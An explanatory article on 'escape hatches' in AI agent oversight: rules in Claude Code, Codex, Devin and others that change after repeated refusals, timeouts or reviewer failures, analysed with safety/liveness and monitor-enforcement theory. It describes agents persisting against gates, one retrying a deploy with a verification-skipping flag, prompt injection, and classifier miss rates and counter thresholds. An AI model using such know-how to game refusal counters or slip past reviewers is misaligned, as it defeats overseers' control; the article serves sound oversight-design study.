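# Escape hatches in AI oversight: rules that give way when an agent is blocked, and whether agents exploit them

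## What an escape hatch in AI oversight is

An escape hatch in AI oversight is a rule that changes how a check on an AI system behaves after the check has blocked the system several times, waited too long for an answer or lost its reviewer. These systems are agents, AI models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools, for example to run commands on a computer or send messages. Developers add a gate, a check that allows or blocks each proposed tool call before it runs. Escape hatches exist because a gate that only refuses and waits can halt a task permanently. Some hand the decision to a person, some end the agent's work, and some allow actions the gate would otherwise have blocked.

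Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as working in a self-directed loop: it plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and adjusts, until it finishes or needs a person's input. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into tool calls (requests to run a command or use a service), carries them out and returns the results. The harness also applies the permission rules, so the gate is part of the harness. The reviewer is whatever decides at the gate, which may be a fixed rule, a classifier that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, a second AI model or a person.

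### A refused deploy command

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro whose agent ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three pull requests, which are proposed code changes ready for review. Suppose another engineer asks a coding agent at 10 p.m. to move a billing service to a new database library and have it running by morning, then goes to bed. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can edit the project's files and run local commands but cannot reach the network. Nobody reviews what it does there. By 1 a.m. it has rewritten the code, and the tests pass. It then issues the command to deploy the new version to the company's live servers, which has to run outside the sandbox.

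The harness holds the command and passes it to the reviewer, which refuses. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic lists production deploys among the actions this mode blocks by default. The agent may then try to get around the check. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from Anthropic's incident log, in which a deploy command failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with a flag that skips verification.

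The engineer is asleep. If the harness can only refuse and wait, the agent sits idle until somebody wakes up.

### What refusing and waiting costs

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) shows how often an agent asks to leave its sandbox, using an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 required permission to cross its boundary, and under manual approval each would have interrupted a person. A second agent reviewed them instead, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

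Approvals accounted for nearly all of the reduction from 720 interruptions to 3. Letting the agent continue after a refusal prevented only four interruptions, but without it the work would have halted seven times instead of three. The seven denied actions were the ones the reviewer judged too risky to run, so any rule that loosens after a refusal applies to the most suspect actions. The exact ratios should not be generalized far, because seven denials are too few to establish a rate, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that the ratios depend on the use case, the environment and the sandbox settings. Across OpenAI's internal deployment, they report that Codex found an acceptable solution after a denial in more than half of cases.

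Some refusals are wrong. When Anthropic ran its classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by employees, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If each false block ended the session, and errors occurred independently at that rate, a session of 200 harmless calls would have about a 55% chance of being ended by mistake (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). Claude Code instead returns the refusal to the agent with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path, so a false block usually leads to just one retry.

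*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging changes to agents before they go live, calls the two designs stopping gates and retry gates. A stopping gate ends the episode at the first action it rejects, while a retry gate refuses the action and lets the agent try again. An escape hatch that opens only after repeated refusals needs a retry gate, because a stopping gate allows only one refusal per episode.

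People who tire of waiting may also remove or weaken the checks. Trębacz and colleagues describe Codex users who switch to full access, where the local environment enforces no rules, and others who approve commands without understanding them. Others write permission rules so broad that the sandbox hardly matters. For example, a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt.

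Both companies published these observations while arguing for their own automated reviewers, and the figures do not separate people who gave up on the prompts from people who never wanted a gate. Still, they make it plausible that a gate which always refuses and waits will, in practice, provide less oversight than one with a well-chosen exit. But an agent that proceeds whenever it is in doubt risks misreading what the user wanted, as Anthropic points out.

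### Triggers and responses

Escape hatches differ in what triggers them and what they do once triggered. The trigger may be a number of blocks, a length of time, or a failure of the reviewer itself.

Claude Code counts blocked actions, and after repeated blocks (three in a row is enough), auto mode pauses and the harness goes back to asking the user. Codex also counts blocks, but OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a circuit breaker that interrupts the agent's turn, the stretch of work that follows one request from the user. Claude Code keeps another count at the end of a task. Users can attach their own checks, called hooks, at fixed points in the work, and a Stop hook runs when the agent tries to finish, for instance to confirm that the tests pass. According to Anthropic, if a Stop hook blocks too many times in a row, the harness overrides it and ends the turn with a warning, so the engineer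 in the example could wake to work that never passed its final check.

Other escape hatches open after a time limit. According to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, the coding agent Devin shows the user its plan and by default goes ahead if it gets no feedback within a short wait, though the user can make it wait for approval. According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, its agent Jules also has a timer that eventually approves the plan if the user navigates away.

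The code editor Cursor instead treats silence as a refusal. In a thread on its user forum, *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a reply explains that a request to switch modes can expire while the user is in another window, and that the harness then reports a rejection to the agent. Refusing by default can be less cautious than approving, as it was for the users in that thread, who wanted the agent to switch into a planning mode and lost the planning step.

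The third trigger is a reviewer that crashes, returns unreadable output or is blocked by another system. Claude Code has several rules for this. When a separate safety check refuses the classifier's own request, the harness fails closed, meaning it blocks the action. When Anthropic's server does not review a session, the harness falls back to a classifier that it calls itself. User-written hooks mostly fail open. Anthropic warns that a hook that crashes or times out before a tool call does not block the call by default, and offers a setting that reverses this for some types of hook.

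The response matters more for safety than the trigger. A relaxation is an escape hatch that lets through an action or result the original check would have stopped. The table sorts these examples by response, and a cell is empty where none of them fits.

| Response | After a count of blocks | After a waiting time | When the reviewer fails | Relaxation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the action | | Devin and Jules start on an unapproved plan | | Yes |
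| Skip the check | Claude Code overrides a Stop hook | Claude Code goes on without a timed-out hook | Claude Code goes on without a crashed hook | Yes |
| Change the reviewer | Claude Code asks the user | | Claude Code turns to another classifier | Only if the new reviewer is more lenient |
| Keep the refusal and try another route | Claude Code in unattended runs | Cursor reports a rejection to the agent | Claude Code denies an action that has no verdict | No |
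| End the turn | Codex interrupts the agent | | Claude Code can end the turn if verdicts keep failing to arrive | No |
| Stop the run | Claude Code in unattended runs, under an earlier design | | | No |

Allowing an action and skipping a check can look alike from outside. When a harness allows the action, it treats the lack of a response as approval. When it skips a check, any other checks still apply. For example, after a hook times out, the tool call still goes through the ordinary permission rules. The effect of skipping a check therefore depends on which other checks remain. If the hook was the only check between the agent and the live servers, skipping it has the same effect as allowing the action.

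A change of reviewer is harder to classify. When OpenAI replaces the user with a second agent, it calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", which is accurate if the new reviewer applies the same standard. But if a tired person who approves nearly every prompt replaces a strict classifier, the written rules are unchanged but enforced less strictly. Overnight, switching to a person may also achieve nothing, because the person is asleep and the agent still has to wait.

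Unattended runs therefore need their own rule, and Anthropic has changed that rule. In the design it first described, the harness ended the process when an unattended run reached the limit. In the documentation as of November 2026, the action stays blocked while the agent keeps working. Both versions block the deploy command, but the newer one lets the agent keep trying.

### The question of persistence

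A rule that relaxes after repeated blocks favours an agent that keeps trying over one that accepts the first refusal. Developers train agents to complete tasks, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that this creates "pressure to treat an approval boundary as just another obstacle to overcome". They monitor for attempts by Codex to game the reviewer, and one reason they give for stopping the agent after repeated denials is to make such gaming less likely. Under the rules described in Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, an agent that insists on blocked actions will eventually trigger a prompt to the user. For the agent in the example, four refused deploy commands could therefore lead to an interrupted turn under Codex's rules, but to another chance of approval under Claude Code's.

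If persistence opens an escape hatch, the central question is whether an agent optimised to finish tasks learns to persist for that reason. Researchers can test this by removing the hatch, or keeping the agent from learning that it exists, and seeing whether the agent gives up sooner. Knowing about a gate can change how an agent behaves. Zhao and colleagues' method assumes that the agent does not anticipate the change under study, and in their experiments, predictions for a gate that the agent had heard about in advance failed to match live runs.

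An agent that retries honestly would do the same without an escape hatch. It may take the refusal for a temporary fault, or correct what the reviewer objected to and resubmit the command. Such retries can lead to many refusals. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents in restricted environments, reports an average of 10.5 denials in trials that ran into the network block, compared with 1.4 for blocks on privileged operations. On the tasks that the restrictions affected, failing trials had 2.7 times as many blocked actions as passing ones. A long run of denials shows that an agent kept trying but doesn't establish its motive.

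An outside attacker can also cause an agent to persist against a gate. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, and those instructions can steer it towards an action that the gate refuses. The agent's persistence then serves the attacker's aim, and the agent need not have learned anything about hatches. Anthropic lists prompt injection as one of four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The others are overeagerness to help the user, an honest mistake about what an action will affect, and a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own. An agent that had learned to get past a gate by trying repeatedly would probably be closest to the overeager case, since it could still be pursuing exactly what the engineer asked for. Training that tended to reward repeated attempts could teach this behaviour without giving the agent a hidden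 aim.

All of these can leave the same trace in the harness's records, such as four refused deploy commands between 1:00 and 1:10 a.m. Records from a gate that never refused anything are even less useful. Zhao and colleagues had a log of 7,200 episodes from such a system, but it never showed what the agent does after a refusal, so they could not decide from the log alone whether either of two proposed retry gates was acceptable. They had to restore saved states from the blocked episodes and run the agent from there.

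## Why a gate cannot guarantee both safety and progress

The engineer who leaves an agent to deploy a billing service overnight wants no deployment without approval, but also wants the job finished by morning. Computer scientists have studied such pairs of requirements since the 1970s, mainly for programs made of several processes that run at once. Their results show which of the two a gate can guarantee, and why a rule meant to guarantee both must fail at one of them in some cases.

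### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the requirements on a program into two types. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In Lamport's example, the safety property is that a program given correct input never stops with a wrong output, and the liveness property is that it eventually stops. A program that runs forever satisfies this safety property, so a proof of correctness needs both.

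Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that terminates repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A prefix is a finite beginning of an execution. P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a prefix that no continuation can repair, which later authors call a bad prefix:

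σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P

Here σᵢ is the first i states of the execution σ, and σᵢβ is that prefix followed by the continuation β. P is a liveness property if every prefix α, whatever has happened in it, still has some continuation inside P:

for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P

"No deploy command runs without approval" is a safety property. A log that ends with an unapproved command is a bad prefix, meaning that nothing that happens later, not even a rollback, can remove the violation. "The migration eventually finishes" is a liveness property. The migration could still finish after a month of refusals, so no log, however long, can prove that the requirement has failed.

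Many requirements combine safety and liveness, such as "the deployment eventually happens, and approval comes before it". Alpern and Schneider prove that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property, C, is the smallest one that contains P. Executions in C but outside P fail without ever making an irreparable mistake. The liveness property, G, contains all executions except those. An execution is therefore in both C and G exactly when it is in P.

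We still have to show that G is a liveness property. Suppose some prefix had no continuation in G. All its continuations would then lie in C but outside P. Removing them from C would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, which contradicts the choice of C. In the deployment example, C is "no deployment before approval" and G is "the deployment eventually happens". Anyone specifying a gate can separate the requirements this way and ask how an escape hatch affects each part.

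### A deadline turns progress into a safety property

A requirement that a job eventually finish is of little use to an engineer, because a job that finishes next year satisfies it. In practice people want progress by a deadline, and adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of availability, the requirement that users can get at a resource. "Nobody is denied the resource forever" is not a safety property, because access could still come after any finite wait. If the designer sets a maximum waiting time, the requirement becomes a safety property, because nothing that happens later can undo a denial that has exceeded the maximum.

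The same reasoning applies to "the task makes progress within k steps". If k steps pass without progress, the prefix is bad and no later success repairs it. An escape hatch's threshold is such a deadline. If the requirement were only that the task eventually makes progress, a gate could refuse forever and no one could name the moment it broke the requirement. With a threshold of three blocks, the harness has to do something definite after the third.

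A gate cannot enforce every safety property, though. Schneider notes that some safety properties have no enforcement mechanism of the kind he studies. A limit on waiting time in seconds illustrates the problem, because if the deadline arrives without an approval, the limit is violated even if the gate halts the agent. The gate also doesn't control the reviewer's verdict. The harness can request an approval, but if it issues one itself, nobody has reviewed the action.

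### Deriving the conflict

Let D be a class of actions that need approval, such as deployments to live servers. Consider two requirements:

- **S:** no action in D runs without the reviewer's approval.
- **L:** after k blocks in a row, the task moves forward at the next step.

The letter L stands for liveness, since L expresses the wish for progress, although its threshold makes it formally a safety property.

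Now suppose that the task can't move forward unless an action in D runs, and that the reviewer refuses every such action. Once the agent has proposed the deploy command k times and the reviewer has refused it each time, L requires the task to move forward. S fails if the harness runs an action in D without approval, and L fails if it doesn't run one. This conflict arises however the gate works and however good the reviewer's judgement is, so improving either can't remove it.

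The conflict between safety and progress may still be rare. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, the agent found a safer route after most of the few denials, so those tasks had not needed the refused action. A guarantee must also cover the remaining cases. If the agent keeps proposing the same dangerous action, a correct reviewer refuses it every time, so a rule that relaxes the gate when the agent is blocked can take effect even though the reviewer is working correctly.

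An escape hatch determines in advance whether a gate gives up safety or progress. Relaxing the gate's rule gives up safety. For example, if safety requires the user to approve a plan, Devin gives it up by starting on the plan after a short wait. Claude Code gives up progress in unattended runs, where a blocked action stays blocked however often the agent proposes it.

The remaining option is to redefine progress. Codex interrupts the turn after repeated denials, which meets both requirements if "moves forward" includes stopping to ask the user a question. The billing service is still not running in the morning, so this helps only if the engineer would accept a clear question instead of a finished job. Many would, because the alternative is an unapproved change to a system that handles money.

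Changing the reviewer does not guarantee both requirements. If S requires the original reviewer's approval, acting on anyone else's approval violates S. If S allows approval from either reviewer, S holds, but the second reviewer may also refuse, and then L fails. The change produces progress only when the second reviewer approves what the first refused, and whether that is an improvement depends on which reviewer has better judgment.

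### Slow reviewers and dead ones

So far the reviewer has always answered. A silent reviewer raises a different problem, which has been studied in distributed computing. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson consider a group of processes that each start with the value 0 or 1, exchange messages and must all agree on one value. Their model is asynchronous, which means it sets no limit on how slowly a process runs or how long a message takes. The processes have no synchronized clocks, so they cannot use timeouts, and they cannot tell whether another process has died or is just slow.

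Fischer and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, no protocol can guarantee a decision if even one process may stop without warning. This holds even when the network delivers every message correctly and no process behaves maliciously.

The proof calls a situation bivalent if both outcomes are still possible, and it first shows that some starting situation is bivalent. Suppose none were. If the possible starting situations are arranged so that neighbours differ in the initial value of a single process, then somewhere a situation that must end in 0 sits next to one that must end in 1. Suppose the process in which they differ sends no messages from the start. The other processes receive the same messages in both cases, so they reach the same decision, which is a contradiction.

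Fischer and colleagues then show that from any bivalent situation, and for any message still on its way, some order of events delivers that message and leaves the situation bivalent. Repeating this step forever produces an execution in which every process keeps working, every message arrives and no process ever decides. The protocol therefore fails on liveness, because it may never reach a decision, even if it never produces a wrong result.

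A harness that waits for a silent reviewer has a similar problem. Without a limit on the reviewer's response time, an hour of silence could mean that a server has crashed or that a person will answer in a minute. Using a timeout means assuming a limit, and that assumption may be false.

Fischer and colleagues left open the possibility of reaching agreement in practice and called for models with more realistic assumptions about timing. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer developed several in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988). Under partial synchrony, either message delay has a fixed but unknown limit, or it has a known limit that holds only after some unknown moment, called the global stabilization time. Dwork and colleagues reject picking a limit and treating any process that exceeds it as faulty, because if the limit is too short, the protocol could soon count every process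 as faulty.

They separate the two kinds of requirement instead. The processes must never disagree, however long messages take, but they have to reach a decision only if delays eventually settle. Dwork and colleagues show that a protocol which works whenever delays eventually settle will also never produce a disagreement when they don't. Suppose it did produce one in a network that never settled. The disagreement would happen at some finite moment, and the network could still settle afterwards. The protocol would then have failed in a network that eventually settles, contrary to the assumption. The execution up to the disagreement is again Alpern and Schneider's bad prefix, because a safety violation is complete at a definite moment and later good conditions cannot undo it.

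### How Paxos and Raft use timeouts

Paxos and Raft are algorithms that let a group of servers keep identical records even when some of them fail. Both rely on timeouts to make progress, but a timeout never changes what counts as a correct record.

*Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001) describes a protocol, Paxos, in which servers called proposers suggest values and servers called acceptors vote on them. The group has chosen a value once a majority of acceptors accepts the same numbered proposal. Before making a proposal, a proposer asks a majority of acceptors to promise to ignore proposals numbered lower than its own, and to report the highest-numbered proposal each has accepted. If they report any, the proposer must propose the value from the highest-numbered one. Any two majorities share at least one acceptor, so a later proposal cannot overturn a value already chosen.

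Two proposers can still block each other forever, each cancelling the other's proposal with a higher-numbered one. Lamport's remedy is to elect one proposer as leader. Because of the impossibility result, a reliable election needs either randomness or real time, such as timeouts. If the election fails and two proposers act as leader, work may stall, but the group still cannot choose two different values. An acceptor can also ignore any request without endangering safety, much as a gate can refuse any action without violating S.

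*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) presents Raft, which gives the timeout a more visible role. In Raft, a leader sends regular signals to the other servers. A server that receives no signal for a randomly chosen period, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds, acts as if there is no working leader and stands for election. It needs votes from a majority to win, and each server votes at most once per round. If the vote splits, the candidates wait and try again. Ongaro and Ousterhout require that "safety must not depend on timing", so faulty clocks and long delays can at worst make the system unavailable.

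In both algorithms, timeouts affect which node leads and when work proceeds, but not which states the system may enter. A Raft candidate that has failed in nine elections still needs the same majority in the tenth. A relaxation, by contrast, lowers the requirement itself in response to earlier refusals or elapsed time.

A gate can follow the Paxos and Raft principle by keeping the set of permitted actions the same after a threshold is reached. At that point, the harness could end the turn, send the question to someone else or direct the agent to other work. A timer that approves a plan breaks the principle, since it permits an action just because time has passed.

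Replacing the reviewer fits the principle only if the replacement is equally strict. Raft addresses the corresponding problem by having each server refuse to vote for a candidate whose record is less up to date than its own, which ensures that a new leader holds every entry the group has committed. A harness that falls back from a strict classifier to a hurried person needs a comparable reason to trust that person, and a timeout does not provide one.

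The comparison has limits, mainly because a reviewer that refuses has given an answer, whereas the impossibility result concerns answers that never arrive. After a refusal, there is no uncertainty for a timeout to resolve, and S and L conflict even if every clock is perfect. Waiting for the network to settle can let a consensus protocol make progress, but it won't change the answer of a reviewer that rightly refuses a deploy command.

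Paxos also has a different aim from a gate. It can choose any proposed value as long as everyone agrees on it, whereas a gate exists because some proposals are worse than others. Paxos also assumes that servers may stop or restart but otherwise follow the protocol. An agent steered by instructions planted in a web page, or trained in a way that rewards persistence, does not fit that assumption. The lesson from Paxos and Raft therefore applies most directly to reviewers that crash or stop responding. It is also a sensible design rule for repeated refusals, but there it rests on analogy rather than a theorem.

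### What a run-time monitor can enforce

S and L conflict in one particular case. Research on run-time monitors addresses the more general question of which requirements a check can enforce on a running program. Schneider analysed monitors that observe each step and terminate the program when it is about to violate a policy. These monitors include firewalls and most operating-system protections, and they correspond to the stopping gates described earlier.

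Schneider proves that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor sees one execution and has no information about its future. If the execution so far is unacceptable, the monitor must stop it, even if some continuation would have put things right, because the program might end before then. The monitor must also reject a bad execution after a finite time. Together these conditions describe a safety property.

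Several monitors used together enforce all of their policies at once, so if a harness skips one check, the others still hold. A monitor that enforces a stricter policy than S also enforces S, because forbidding more can never violate a safety property. An escape hatch that ends the agent's turn after three refusals therefore preserves S. Schneider illustrates the drawback of strictness with the extreme case, a policy that forbids every execution and so prevents any progress.

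To rule out such useless solutions, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) judges a monitor by two standards. A monitor is sound if everything it lets through obeys the policy, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of executions that already obeyed the policy. The paper then studies edit automata, monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert actions on its behalf. Edit automata can enforce every safety property that a monitor can reasonably compute. They can also enforce some liveness properties and some properties that are neither, because they can hold an action back and release it later.

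Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks how much of this power remains for a gate in front of an AI agent's tool calls, which often have irreversible effects. Ray's running example is an assistant that sends email and makes payments. Its gate looks at the actions that have already taken effect and at the proposed action, then allows, blocks or replaces it. In practice, only a fallible judge can decide questions such as whether an email contains personal information, but Ray's first theorem assumes an oracle that always answers them correctly.

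Theorem 1 states that a deterministic gate can enforce a policy soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and a register automaton can recognise its good prefixes. Good prefixes are the action sequences that contain no violation yet, and a register automaton is a simple machine with a fixed set of internal states, a few slots for storing data and, in Ray's version, counters. The theorem assumes that at least one action sequence satisfies the policy. A daily cap on transfers to each recipient qualifies, because the gate can keep a running total and refuse the transfer that would exceed the cap.

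For one direction of the proof, the gate runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks any action that would turn a good prefix into a bad one. For the other direction, suppose a gate enforced a policy that was not a safety property. Some sequence of actions would then violate the policy even though every prefix of it could be extended to a sequence that complies. A transparent gate must allow each step, because the agent might still be complying. The gate therefore allows the whole violating sequence and is not sound.

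Ray's Proposition 1 shows how irreversibility limits a gate, using the policy that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives and then release both. A gate has to allow or block the payment when the agent proposes it. Blocking it interferes with an agent that was going to confirm, but if the gate allows it, the confirmation may never come and the money can't be recovered, so no gate can guarantee both safety and progress.

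A deadline makes this policy enforceable but does not guarantee progress. Suppose a confirmation must follow a payment within five actions. Once four other actions have taken effect after the payment, the gate can prevent a violation by refusing everything except the confirmation. But it cannot make the agent confirm. In Ray's model, a blocked action has no effect and does not count towards the five, so an agent that never confirms stays stuck forever without violating the policy.

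Current tools show the same division. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *VIGIL*, a run-time monitor for agents that use packaged skills. It checks rules about the order of tool calls and the data that flows between them. On 152 labelled agent runs, it detected 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. If a required earlier step is missing, the monitor blocks the pending call. If a rule requires a later step, the monitor checks for it when the run ends, too late to block the action that triggered the rule. A gate can therefore enforce "no deployment before the tests pass" but not "every deployment is eventually followed by a passing test", so it is better to state requirements as preconditions where possible.

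Ray's theorem does not cover escape hatches. It assumes that a block has no outside effect, and it leaves out delays, retries and any counters that a block advances. The theorem's gate bases its decisions on actions that took effect, so it cannot respond to the number of refusals. Ray also makes no claim about handing decisions to people who can err. Ray shows separately that a reviewer's error rates do not determine how a gate performs once blocking changes what the agent proposes next.

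In Schneider's more general setting, refusals can count as steps, so a relaxation can be stated precisely, for example as the policy "no action in D runs without approval, unless k refusals in a row came just before it". This is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it exactly by counting refusals. But it is weaker than S, so enforcing it does not enforce S. It also gives the agent some control over when the exception applies, because the agent decides how many times to propose an action that the reviewer will refuse.

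## Limits on repeated refusals

If a rule takes effect after a set number of refusals, its designer has to decide what raises the count, what resets it, and what the harness does when the count reaches the limit. Claude Code and Codex both react to three refusals in a row, but they differ on most of the other choices. Those differences determine how many refused attempts an agent can make before the rule takes effect.

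### The two pairs of counters

In Claude Code's auto mode, the harness keeps two counts of classifier blocks for each session. The first counts consecutive blocks and, according to Anthropic's September 2026 documentation, resets to zero after any allowed action. The November version no longer describes this reset. The second is a running total, which allowed actions do not affect.

Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and the harness goes back to prompting the user. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action. The total resets to zero only after it reaches 20, so a pause caused by three blocks in a row does not reset it. Anthropic does not let users change either threshold.

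Codex also keeps two counts, but both apply to a single turn. Its circuit breaker trips after three consecutive denials, or after 10 denials among the last 50 reviews in the turn. Any review that doesn't end in a denial resets the consecutive count. When the breaker trips, the harness shows a warning and aborts the turn. OpenAI says these numbers are for the current open-source version, so they may change.

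| Counter | Product | Threshold | What clears it | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive blocks | Claude Code | 3 | An allowed action | Bursts |
| Consecutive denials | Codex | 3 | Any review that does not end in denial, or a new turn | Bursts |
| Denials in a rolling window | Codex | 10 of the last 50 reviews | Old reviews dropping out of the window, or a new turn | Rate |
| Total blocks | Claude Code | 20 per session | Only the pause that this counter triggers | Lifetime total |

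Suppose the agent in the overnight example gets two refusals for its deploy command, then runs a harmless command that the reviewer allows, then gets three more refusals. The count of consecutive refusals goes 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3, and both harnesses step in at the fifth refusal. Claude Code's total count is then 5. If the engineer approves the action in the morning and auto mode resumes, another 15 refusals in that session will pause it again, however far apart they are.

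Claude Code does not count a denial toward either threshold if a separate safety check refused the classifier's own request. Codex reports a reviewer's timeout to the agent separately from a denial and tells it that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

### Bursts, rates and totals

A limit on consecutive refusals reacts quickly to bursts, such as an agent repeatedly resubmitting the same command. But any allowed action resets the count, so refusals scattered over an hour of productive work may never reach three in a row. Both products use a second counter for this case.

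Codex's rolling window limits the rate of refusals. A turn can contain up to 9 denials in any 50 reviews, or 18%, without tripping the breaker, so a turn with 500 reviews could include up to 90. Claude Code instead limits the total, allowing 20 blocks whether the classifier has reviewed 100 actions or 5,000. A good classifier would block roughly 20 of 5,000 actions by mistake, but 20 blocks in 100 actions would be a sign that something is badly wrong.

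Whether to limit the rate of refusals or their total depends on what the limit is for. A high refusal rate is a good sign that an agent is stuck, and a rate limit doesn't penalise long sessions. But if each new attempt at a dangerous action has some chance of getting past the reviewer, the number of attempts matters, and only a limit on total refusals caps it.

### How Claude Code's classifier decides

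Whether an agent doing honest work reaches these thresholds depends on how often the reviewer refuses harmless actions. In Claude Code, file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder normally skip the classifier, as do actions that match narrow rules the user has written. The classifier checks the rest, mainly shell commands and network requests, in two stages, which Anthropic described in March 2026.

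The first stage answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the second stage receives the same input with an instruction to reason carefully, and its answer determines whether the action runs. Most actions pass the first stage, so the harness rarely uses the slower second stage.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls by employees, 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in employees' sessions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

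| | Harmless calls blocked (real traffic) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions the first stage flagged, so it can overturn a block but never add one. It removes about 95% of the false blocks, but it also clears some dangerous actions, which raises the miss rate on the real cases from 6.6% to 17%.

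That 17% is about 9 of the 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only cases that somebody noticed, because an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history.

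Anthropic has since changed the system, and its August 2026 post reports that auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) in a controlled study. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also attacked the classifier, which missed 12% of Apollo's attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. These tests used different cases from the March tests, so the figures do not form a single trend. The August post gives no new rate of false blocks, so the calculations below use the March rate of 0.4%.

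### False blocks in a long session

If the classifier wrongly blocks a share p of harmless actions, n harmless actions produce np false blocks on average. With p = 0.004, 2,000 actions produce 8 false blocks and 5,000 produce 20, which is Claude Code's limit for a session. This assumes that Anthropic's 10,000 calls all reached the classifier, so n counts only actions that do. A session with 5,000 such actions would also contain many file reads and edits.

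If errors are independent, the number of false blocks varies around its average and closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The chance of at least 20 false blocks is then about 1 in 4,000 after 2,000 actions, 53% after 5,000 and 98% after 7,500. An agent that never attempts anything dangerous will therefore reach the session limit if it works long enough.

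Most sessions are probably far too short for the session limit to matter, so it mainly concerns agents that run for many hours. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the company Gusto included a denial. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, false blocks alone would produce that share if every session had just 26 harmless reviewed actions (1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.10). This comparison is rough, since session lengths vary and some of the denials were presumably correct.

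The limit barely disrupts a user at the keyboard, who sees about one extra prompt per 5,000 reviewed actions. If the engineer has gone to bed, though, the same prompt can stall the work for the rest of the night. With the first stage alone, which wrongly blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, the agent would reach the limit of 20 after about 235 harmless actions on average. The limit is therefore tolerable largely because of the second stage, which also raises the miss rate.

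Three false blocks in a row are a different matter. If errors are independent, the average number of harmless actions before the first such run is

(p⁻³ − 1) / (1 − p) ≈ 15.7 million.

Chance alone would also almost never trip Codex's rolling limit of 10 denials in 50 reviews. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer denied 7 of 720 requests, or about 1%. If denials were independent and occurred at that rate, fewer than one in ten billion sets of 50 reviews would reach the limit. So when either limit trips, the refusals almost certainly have a common cause.

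### Why false blocks cluster

The agent may be the common cause of repeated blocks. Anthropic's March account presents the limits as a backstop against "a compromised or overeager agent" that keeps pushing for something the user would not want. But according to its November documentation, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure. That context tends to stay missing, so the classifier wrongly blocks the next similar action too.

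For example, the classifier by default trusts only the working folder and the remote code repositories linked to that folder when the session starts. It treats everything else, including the company's own storage, as external until someone configures it as trusted. If a task requires 40 uploads to that storage, the classifier may treat all 40 as possible data leaks.

Claude Code's own requests to the classifier leave out the results of tool calls, so some facts never reach it. Suppose a script prints the name of a temporary folder, the agent stores the name in a variable, and the agent then issues a command to delete the folder named by the variable. The classifier cannot determine what the command would delete, so it blocks the command, and will block it again if the agent resends it unchanged. The agent can clear this particular block by writing out the full path.

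The user's messages can also cause a series of blocks. If the engineer wrote "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployments until a later message lifts the condition, even if the agent judges that the condition has been met. These blocks are correct, but they cluster because they come from the same instruction. An approval normally covers only one action, so if the engineer approves one risky step without making the approval a standing one, the classifier blocks the next step of the same kind.

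Even mild clustering makes three false blocks in a row much more common. Suppose the classifier still wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions overall, but after each false block it has a 50% chance (a figure invented for illustration) of wrongly blocking the next action too. In 2,000 harmless actions there are still 8 false blocks on average, but they come in about 4 groups, and a quarter of the groups reach three. The agent then hits the limit of three in a row about once per 2,000 harmless actions, instead of once per 15.7 million. An agent doing honest work is therefore likely to reach this limit before the session total.

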